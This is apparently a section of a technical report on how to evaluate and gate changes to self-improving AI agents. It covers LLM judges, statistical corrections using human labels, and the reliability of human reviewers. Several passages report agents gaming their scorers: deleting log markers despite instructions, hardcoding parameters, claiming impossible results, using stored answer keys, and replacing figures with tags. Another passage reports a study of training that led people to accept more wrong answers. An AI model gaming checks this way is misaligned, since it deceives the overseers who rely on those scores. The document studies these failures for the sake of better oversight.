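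The other half of the test is to plant bad changes among the proposals and count how many the gate rejects. The planted changes should be ones a judge might like. One change might make the agent promise refunds warmly and confidently without checking whether the customer qualifies. Another might make it write longer reports that leave out an unfavourable finding.

Researchers test judges in a similar way on single outputs. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds 12 kinds of misleading features to outputs and reports accuracy on the unaltered outputs separately, so that good results on ordinary cases don't hide a weakness. It finds that even strong judges are susceptible to several of the 12 kinds. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) measures how often a judge still picks the correct output after such a change. It also swaps the order of the outputs and checks whether the verdict stays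 the same, to detect a preference for whichever comes first. A team that asks a judge to compare old and new outputs can easily run the same swap test.

Even if the gate rejects all 20 planted changes, its true miss rate for such changes could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it rejects 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and a loop may find others, so the comparison across rounds is also needed.

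The team should run the pressure test again when it changes the judge, because even a small edit can change its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, showing a judge mostly examples with a positive verdict made it more lenient without bringing it closer to human opinion.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A biased judge can still be useful if the team knows how large the bias is. Prediction-powered inference estimates the bias from a small sample that people have also labelled. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse the method for the case where every verdict is either pass or fail. The estimate of the true pass rate is

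(judge's mean on all outputs) + (mean of human minus judge on the labelled outputs).

Suppose an automated judge grades 2,000 outputs and passes 62% of them. People label 100 of these, chosen at random. On that sample, their pass rate is 7 points lower than the judge's, and they disagree with the judge on about 20% of outputs. The corrected pass rate estimate is 62% − 7% = 55%.

The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts. The judge's mean contributes 0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000, or about 0.0001. Each human-minus-judge difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the correction contributes (0.20 − 0.07²) / 100, or about 0.002. Adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would have given 5 points, and reaching 4.5 would take about 120 labels, so the 2,000 automated verdicts improved precision about as much as 20 more human labels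 would have.

Grading more outputs with the judge would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled cases. It is better to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Here the correlation is about 0.6, so the corrected estimate should get a weight of about 0.58. This reduces the standard error to about 4 points, roughly what 150 human labels would give without the judge.

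Another approach is to estimate how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimate. In the example, the judge passes about 88% of the outputs that people pass and 30% of those that people fail. A simple version of the correction gives (0.62 − 0.30) / (0.88 − 0.30), which is again about 55%.

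These two rates also show why a correction for the old agent may be wrong for the new one. Suppose a new prompt makes bad replies sound more confident, so the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. The replies are no better and the true pass rate is still 55%, but the judge's pass rate rises from 62% to 66.5%. If the team applies the old correction, it will record a 4.5-point improvement that did not happen.

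*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for both. Dorner and colleagues put a bound on the possible error. If a team knows only that its judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the judge's pass rate could be wrong by 20 points in either direction. The judge could then rank two versions wrongly unless their true pass rates differed by more than 40 points, which is much larger than the effect of most proposed changes.

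The team therefore needs new human labels for each version it wants to measure, and enough of them to detect a growing bias. With 100 labels per version, the change in bias between two versions has a standard error of about 6 points, so a shift from −7 to −15 might be chance. With 400 labels per version, the standard error is about 3 points.

### The factor-of-two limit

If an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, an unbiased correction to its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit holds however many outputs the judge grades.

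The condition is that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds. Suppose an agent's work is good 90% of the time, and in every 100 outputs the judge rejects all ten bad ones but also 15 good ones. It agrees with people on 85% of outputs, but 15 of the 25 it rejects are good, and its verdicts are only loosely correlated with the true ones. Each human label is then worth at most 1.5 labels without the judge, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. A judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time and save no labels.

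The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, randomly chosen labels and a method that uses only the verdicts, not the content of each case. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.

The support example with a 55% pass rate does not meet the condition, because the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. Its labels could in principle have more than doubled in value, but the gain was only about 50%. Dorner and colleagues found similar results in experiments on two benchmarks with 2024 models. The gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when a leading model graded a much weaker one.

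The most useful way around the limit is to find a task that is much easier to check than to do. If a judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the agent, for example, the limit rises from two to ten. Labelling a well-chosen set of outputs instead of a random one may also help, though the paper's experiments suggest that the improvement is usually modest.

The limit applies to measuring a pass rate, and a gate doesn't always require an accurate measurement, since it may only have to detect terrible proposals. But when a team wants to know whether a good agent has become slightly better, it should expect to still need expert labels, though fewer of them with a judge.

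### Who decides

The results of the tests point to one of four arrangements.

| What the tests found | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The outcome arrives in time, and the score holds up under pressure | The score |
| The outcome is late or needs judgement, but experts agree, the judge matches them, and the score holds up under pressure | The score, with regular checks by experts |
| The score reliably rejects bad changes, but some of the changes it accepts are also bad | The score filters, and people decide on what remains |
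| Experts disagree, the judge fails to match them, or the score rises without real improvement | People, without the score |

A filter is useful only if its rejections are sound. Nobody normally looks at the changes it discards, so experts should review a random sample of them now and then. Some teams might prefer a judge that decides only the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to experts. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can bias an evaluation if the judge refers good work more often than bad, or the reverse. To avoid that, the team should include the experts' verdicts in the final result instead of reporting only the judge's.

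How accurate a score must be before it can be used alone to accept changes depends partly on how many of the proposed changes are improvements. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposals are improvements, and that the gate accepts half of those and 5% of the other 80. It accepts 14 changes, 4 of which are mistakes. Although the gate rejects 95% of bad changes, about 29% of its acceptances are wrong because most proposals are bad.

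Now suppose a reviewer examines the 14 accepted changes and catches 70% of the mistakes. On average, the 14 reviews prevent 2.8 wrong acceptances, or one for every five reviews. Ignoring any good changes the reviewer rejects, review is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance costs more than five times the price of a review. At $400 a review, that threshold is $2,000. A clumsy change to the agent's greeting, which someone will notice and reverse within a day, probably costs less than that. A change that doubles the refund limit could cost far more.

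The option "people, without the score" can be less safe than using both. On the same figures, a reviewer who examined all 100 proposals alone and caught 70% of the bad ones would have let 24 bad ones through, compared with about one with the filter. Dropping a score that has passed the tests would make the result worse and give the reviewer more work.

This depends on the reviewer and the judge making different mistakes. The reviewer sees only the changes that the judge rated highly. If both overrate confident prose, the reviewer will catch fewer than 70% of the remaining mistakes. When a score has failed the pressure test, the filter can select the most persuasive bad changes, and the team is better off choosing proposals for review in some other way.

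Relying on people limits how many changes a team can consider. Ren and colleagues recall EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Human grades can also vary with who gives them. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that extending the study to newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. A team that compares this month's agent with last year's may also be comparing two groups of experts. It can reduce this problem by keeping the old outputs and asking the current experts to grade them alongside the new ones.

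The tests should also be stricter when a wrong acceptance would do more harm. Calderon and colleagues' rule of thumb allows a judge the most slack, an ε of 0.2, when it replaces experts, because experts are expensive. But teams often hire experts because mistakes would be serious. Calderon and colleagues list the harm from mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different ε, and they suggest requiring a winning rate above 0.5 when the stakes are high. For the refund limit, a team might set ε to 0.05 or zero, require the judge to beat every expert, and plant 60 bad changes instead of 20. Few judges are likely to pass these tests, and when a judge fails, a person should decide.

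## Comparisons of automated scores with expert verdicts

### Patches that pass the tests

Code can pass a software project's automated tests, even good ones, and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of these two standards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human maintainers had already completed the tasks, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests that the agent could not see. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

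METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found that none could go into the project without substantial further work. This is weak evidence about attempts that pass the tests, because only four of the 15 had passed, and zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One had a fault in its main function despite passing every test. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable.

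Most of these faults concern house style. A project with hundreds of contributors needs consistent documentation and formatting, but a team that wants a one-off script may not care. METR's staff also had to guess what the maintainers would accept, and could have been too strict or too lenient.

In METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes to real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches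 were accepted as often as the human-written ones would score 100%.

The benchmark's pass rate averaged 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24 points higher after it. These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% figure is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. METR's confidence intervals leave out this error, but it is too small to explain the gap.

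House style explains some of the rejections, but probably not most of the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the raw gap was still about 24 points. The review conditions were unrealistic in ways that both hurt and helped the agents. Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to comments, so METR does not claim that they are incapable of meeting the standard.

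For a gate that compares two versions of an agent, the size of the gap between automated scores and expert verdicts matters less than whether it grows as the automated score rises. METR found that the pass rate rose about 10 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. One possible example of a growing gap is the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where many more patches passed the tests but maintainers also found more that passed and still did not work properly. The study is too small to establish whether that is typical, and newer models may differ.

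### Research questions with no answer key

Open-ended research has no equivalent of a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data that a model learned from. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

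The researchers gave the two agent-written papers scores of 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. Yet the agents had completed all the engineering, and had also surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. A checklist of completed steps would have made both projects look successful. The researchers objected to the choice of data and to the reasoning. In the second project, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

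The closest equivalent to an automated score was the AI reviews that the agents could request while they worked. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts'. It raised many of the same criticisms as the experts but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

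A gate that relied on the agents' own reviewer would therefore have been right both times. But neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. It would have helped to test the same reviewer on human papers of known quality, including strong ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the human verdicts were not independent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Both agent papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have been enough to reject them. Still, the graders' objections to the data and reasoning were serious, and it is hard to attribute scores this low to house style. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.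 They plan to test newer models.

### Loops that find faults in the scorer

In these comparisons, nobody had repeatedly selected the work for a high score, as an improvement loop would.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a loop in which coding agents edit their own code. It borrows the idea of a self-rewriting program from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses benchmark results in place of proof. It keeps an archive of versions and can branch from many of them, not only the best. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used the loop to reduce tool-use hallucination, where an agent writes as if it had used a tool when it had not. The scoring function relied on markers in the agent's log that indicate tool use.

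One version, node 114, removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. The scoring function could then no longer detect the fault, so node 114 scored highly without solving the problem. Another version, node 96, made some real progress. The first change in its lineage improved the logs to make hallucinations easier to detect.

The agents could not see the scoring function while they edited themselves. This did not prevent gaming, though the researchers report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the function. A person who read the edit would have had a good chance of noticing that it deleted the markers. This single episode does not show how often such edits occur.

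Later systems in the same family search more effectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to branch from based on how well its descendants perform, which Ren and colleagues describe as approximating the Gödel machine's ideal. Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). But Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) that all three systems keep the evaluation criterion fixed. If that criterion is faulty, a more effective search won't correct it and may find the fault sooner.

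*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a rough count of how often faulty scoring produced apparent gains in one system. Agents looked for better solutions to fourteen problems in fields such as quantum information, compilers and astronomy, and programs scored the results. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their starting solution. Eight of those gains came wholly or partly from scorer faults that Ganesan later had to fix.

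One problem was to build the smallest transformer (the type of network behind language models) that could add ten-digit numbers. The score depended on the number of parameters. Agents turned four of the parameters into constants in the program, which reduced the official count to one, although a strict count gave five.

In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets, which dim a star slightly as they pass in front of it. A program called the referee re-measured each claimed dip in brightness. Under its first version, agents submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, though a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. A later version capped the credit for some kinds of claim, but not for objects seen to dim their star only once or twice. One agent wrote in its notebook that these offered extra credit, and submitted 279 of them. Ganesan himself found another loophole in the fourth version.

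In two of the four gaming incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their notebooks before Ganesan found it in the scores. He calls reading the notebooks "a cheap detector". This works only if agents write down what they are doing, and a loop that penalised such admissions might teach agents not to record their exploits.

Ganesan also tried to have new scorers approved without a human. In each of three autonomous runs, one agent chose a problem and wrote the scorer, and software checked that scorer against cases with known outcomes. Another agent then tried to construct invalid solutions that the scorer would accept. After the search, a further agent checked the best solution without seeing the scorer. One of the three scorers had its scale reversed, so that worse solutions scored higher, and none of the checks caught this. They tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions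 and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly. Scoring two valid solutions whose correct order was known would have exposed the mistake. Ganesan had made the same mistake himself on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent ran.

The eight doubtful gains came from only three of the fourteen problems, so a different set of problems could have given a very different share. Ganesan worked alone, did not repeat the runs, and decided for himself what counted as gaming. Nearly all of his evidence also concerns solutions, not changes to the agent. Only one self-written change reached the gate for agent changes, which rejected it because it doubled the cost. The gate also holds any gain above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a person to review, a rule that fits what he found elsewhere.

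### Measured errors of LLM judges

Ganesan's scorers were ordinary programs, and he could fix each loophole once he had found it. The faults of an LLM judge are harder to locate. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence on self-improving AI, cites an experiment in which a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers.

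LLM judges also tend to favour the work of their own model, a bias called self-preference. The same review cites evidence that this persists even when the judge has an objective rubric. It describes MASS, a system in which one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. The agent improved according to LLM judges, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. Self-preference may have contributed to this difference, though the agent could also have improved only in ways the tests did not measure.

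A related bias may favour machine-written text in general. Iacob and colleagues found that one AI reviewer accepted AI-generated papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. This suggests bias but does not prove it, because nobody knew how good the AI-generated papers were.

The design of a loop can make such biases impossible to measure. In *Autorubric* (2026), a single revision raised an agent skill's rubric score to 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the feedback for the revision and graded the results, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison therefore cannot isolate self-preference.

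Automated scores are sometimes wrong because of a fault in the system around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* lists eleven kinds of evaluation failure in four categories, only one of which is judge bias. The list comes from months of running prompt-improvement loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In one case the agents found stored answer keys in their environment and achieved a 100% pass rate, when their true capability was 68%. Even a perfect judge would have passed those answers. *Grading the Grader* (2026) makes a similar point about data-analysis agents, whose grades combine the agent's errors with the grader's, so a developer who does not separate the two may spend weeks fixing the wrong one.

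Good evidence also supports LLM judges, mostly on narrow questions. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people and an LLM judge marked the same 732 rubric items from 60 pieces of work and agreed on 96.86% of them. The judge also marked a separate set of 556 items three times, and its marks were the same each time for all but three items. This agreement and consistency are impressive, but each submission had about 12 items, so if the 23 disagreements were scattered at random, about a third of the submissions would contain at least one. That is harmless if the items feed into an average, but it could matter if a change must pass every item. The sample also covers only 12 tasks, and the figures describe ordinary submissions, not ones that a loop had selected because the judge scored them highly.

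### A metric grown from ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for doing without a trusted score. It starts from the observation that finding a fault in a piece of work is often easier than saying what makes it good. Its metric therefore combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a program that crashes, a database query that leaves out a necessary grouping step, or a report that makes a claim without a source. Most detectors are ordinary code, but some use a language model to answer one narrow question.

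Each detector reports a fault, reports no fault, or abstains. The metric combines these reports with simple logic, such as "fail the work if any of these three detectors finds a fault". Work passes if the metric finds none of the faults it can recognise, so work that passes may still have other faults.

The metric improves through its own loop. A language model looks for groups of similar failures that the current detectors miss, and writes a new detector for each group. The system admits a new detector only if it catches at least half of its group and raises no false alarm on work known to be good. The loop then tries many combinations of detectors and keeps the one with the highest value of

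S = A × Bʷ − λC.

Here A is the combination's agreement with the labels on ten reference items, five good and five bad. B is its agreement with the majority of the detectors on a larger set of unlabelled work. C is the size of the combination, and w and λ are constants.

The B term makes the loop less likely to keep a metric that fits the ten items by luck. Suppose one metric matches all ten labels but only 60% of the majority verdicts, while another matches nine labels and 90% of the majority verdicts. Ignoring size, with w = 1 the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.81, so the loop keeps the second. For report writing, Zhang and colleagues set w to 0.25, which gives the majority much less influence, and both metrics would score about 0.88.

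Two further rules exclude uninformative metrics. A metric must give usable verdicts on the reference items, and it cannot give the same result (pass, fail or abstain) for every item.

A second loop uses the evolved metric to improve the agent by writing and revising its skills. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Python programming, database queries and the writing of analysts' reports. For each task they kept a locked test set of 40 to 48 items, to which the metric has no access. They compared the agent's gain on this set when the loop used the evolved metric with its gain when the loop used a trusted score. The gain with the evolved metric was 106% of the gain with the trusted score on programming, 110% on database queries and 88% on reports. Given three runs per task and noise of about 5 points per round, the two scores gave about equal results on programming and database queries.

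This is a success for self-improvement without a trusted grader, but it is weaker evidence that the evolved metric could be used to decide which changes to accept. On database queries, the metric matched the true result only half the time, yet the agent kept all of the gain. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards, and the metric for reports passed at least 94% of what it was applied to. Agents trained with such uninformative metrics did as well as the others. The likely explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is that practice alone improves skills, and that error messages from failed attempts are useful even when the pass-or-fail labels are unreliable. Someone who used the uninformative metric to decide which changes to accept would have accepted nearly all of them.

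The system was also given more than the figure of ten items suggests. People wrote 9 to 11 initial detectors for each task, and a fixed list of fault types guided the writing of new ones. On reports, the initial detectors already contained a nearly optimal combination, so evolving the metric added little. The locked items for testing the report metric were also easy to tell apart, since half were sections by the unimproved agent and half were model sections. The metric classified about 85% of them correctly, but a gate usually has to compare two versions of an agent that are much more alike.

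The database task shows that a metric can become less reliable as an agent improves. With the first prompt, most failures were queries that would not run, and the metric agreed with the true result 85% of the time. A better prompt removed most of those failures. The remaining failures were queries that ran but returned wrong values, which the detectors could not recognise, and agreement fell to 50%.

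### The reports that gamed their rubric

Report writing had no exact test, so Zhang and colleagues used a rubric as the trusted score. One part of the rubric counted tags that link numbers in the text to their sources. The first evolved skills raised the rubric score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the agent wrote tags in place of the numbers, leaving about 30% of the tags with no number beside them. The agent also invented confident forecasts to satisfy a style requirement.

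A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the new reports with those the agent had written before it improved. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Excluding ties, it chose the old reports in 88% of pairs, and its explanations mentioned the missing values and the invented forecasts.

The researchers then added a detector for tags without a nearby number and rewrote the feedback that the agent received. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose, but the judge preferred the old reports almost as often as before. Its explanations now cited the tags themselves as a fault. The reports had to contain these tags because other software would later turn them into citations. They rewrote the judge's instructions to explain this and had it judge the same reports again.

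| Reports | New reports preferred, original instructions | New reports preferred, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The repair made a clear difference under the revised instructions, but the instructions mattered more than the repair. The same repaired reports lost 87% of their comparisons under one set of instructions and won 77% under the other. The revised judge also rated the gamed reports about equal to the old ones, so it would have given a much milder warning than the original judge, whose verdict was partly correct but for the wrong reason.

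The researchers' explanation is plausible because the tags were required. However, they wrote the new instructions after seeing the judge's objections, and no person graded the reports. The judge also came from the same model family as the agent. An analyst who uses such reports could have provided independent evidence about which instructions were better by comparing a few dozen pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe the judge as a stand-in for the human acceptance step that a real deployment would keep. The study shows that an outside judge can catch gaming that a loop misses, but not that human acceptance can be dropped.

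### Replacing the evaluator during the search

Other researchers let the evaluator change during the search. In *DUET* (2026), a language model rewrites a grader's prompt each round after reading the agent's spreadsheets and the grader's reports on them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, makes each replacement of the evaluator depend on a fixed set of trusted verdicts, which are real accept-or-reject decisions for a reviewer of scientific papers and human grades for a grader of mathematical proofs.

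The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the stage, a replacement takes over only if it does better on the trusted verdicts. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

To allow for luck, the system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on their results so far. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64. One with 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73 and would rank higher, even though its observed accuracy is lower.

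The most convincing result is in programming, where hidden tests still measured the outcome. On the DeepSWE benchmark, adding an evolving code reviewer to the search raised the agent's pass rate on held-out tasks from 75.0% to 82.1%. The reviewer guided the search but did not score the final result.

The evidence on scientific papers is harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those from a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but leaving it out changes little (43.7% against 25.7%). The reviewers' disagreement is a bigger problem. They accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of the best writer's papers, so the average of 40.5% means little by itself. All four preferred the best writer to the other one, which suggests that its papers changed in a way AI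 reviewers like, but no human reviewer saw any of the papers.

For proofs, including the system's own grader changes which system scores higher. A panel of three graders that included it gave the evolved prover 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-designed system 4.07. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* criticises the inclusion of that grader. Iacob and colleagues report that without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08 respectively. The standard errors are about 0.4, so neither comparison shows a reliable difference.

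Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct their reviewer's leniency towards AI-written papers. Each time they replaced the reviewer, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the human-written ones, with 80% accuracy on the human-written set. They describe it as equally stringent on both.

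Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and there was no evidence of that. The corrected reviewer would still be too lenient towards the AI-written papers if they were much worse, as in Kirgis and colleagues' two cases, and too harsh if they were better. The reviewer had also become stricter overall, since half of the human-written papers in the set had been accepted in reality.

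The trusted verdicts also cover only a fixed collection of papers, while the writer produces new kinds of paper at every stage. Experts could address this by judging a sample of the new papers at each replacement, provided that their verdicts are reliable enough to be decisive.

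## Experiments on the reliability of human reviewers

Experts make mistakes too, and a team can measure how often a reviewer is wrong. The most important error rates at a gate are the false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad changes that a reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good changes that a reviewer rejects.

The experiments below studied such errors in scientific peer review, in reading and programming tasks, and in code review. No participants had to decide whether a changed agent should replace the old one, so the error rates may not apply to that decision.

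### Two committees, the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice sent a random sample of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

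If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate of about 23%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. In 2021 they disagreed on 23.0%, so their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.35. That is above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for testing an LLM judge, but it is low for decisions that each involved at least three reviewers and an area chair. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23.0% disagreement rate counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, the rate is 26.6%.

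If every paper had a correct decision, one committee was wrong each time they disagreed, so the average committee was wrong on at least 11.5% of papers. The true rate could be higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. But some papers could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline pairs as agreements, disagreement fell to 16.0%. They also surveyed the people who had overseen the split decisions, who called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%. The cases most like a reviewer overlooking a fault in an agent were those where one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

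The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar weakness when they checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Review scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05), but they did correlate among rejected papers. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which by itself weakens any correlation, and citations are only a proxy for quality. Still, both results suggest that a reviewer will be more useful for rejecting bad proposals than for choosing the best of several good ones.

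Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where f is the quality that all reviewers perceive, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

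That may be an underestimate. A simulation based on the model, with three reviewers per paper, predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted, but the actual figure was about 50% in both years. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise from ordinary review data, without duplicating any papers. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper matches the disagreement observed in 2021.

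A development team could run the same experiment by sending one proposal in ten to a second reviewer who does not know about the first. This would show how much the verdict depends on who gives it, but not whether it is right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree for a bad reason.

### Answers that people find convincing

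A process that learns what its reviewers like can make their judgements less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to give answers people approve of. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people check each model's output from before and after training.

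The 35 readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. The ten programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model they were checking.

During training, automatic scores stood in for human approval. For the reading task, the score came from a reward model trained on human judgements. For the programming task, it depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers afterwards.

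| Task | Source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, because the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a checker wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed all of the checker's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's version passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

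In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading settings with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher scores no longer came with lower accuracy.

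The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. That code had also truncated roughly a third of the programming prompts. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replied that truncating inputs is common, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a person who has no time to check it.

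The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers still holds. The conditions that the critics call bugs can also arise in an improvement loop that has no bugs. A program that edits the support agent's prompt may not have the records that determine whether a refund was correct, and the reviewer may see only the reply. Making the replies more convincing may then be the easiest way to win approval. If so, giving the program and the reviewer better information could help more than telling the reviewer to be careful.

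### From error rates to accepted mistakes

As with an automated gate, the harm from a reviewer's errors depends on how many proposals are bad. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the reviewer accepts 30% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. The accepted changes are then 30 bad ones and 810 good ones, so 3.6% are bad. If the proposals adapt until the reviewer accepts 60% of the bad ones, that share rises to 6.9%.

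The reviewer's overall acceptance rate rises only from 84% to 87%, so a team that tracked nothing else would probably miss the problem. Wen and colleagues' programmers accepted wrong programs at about the 30% rate assumed here before the model's training, so the assumption is not pessimistic.

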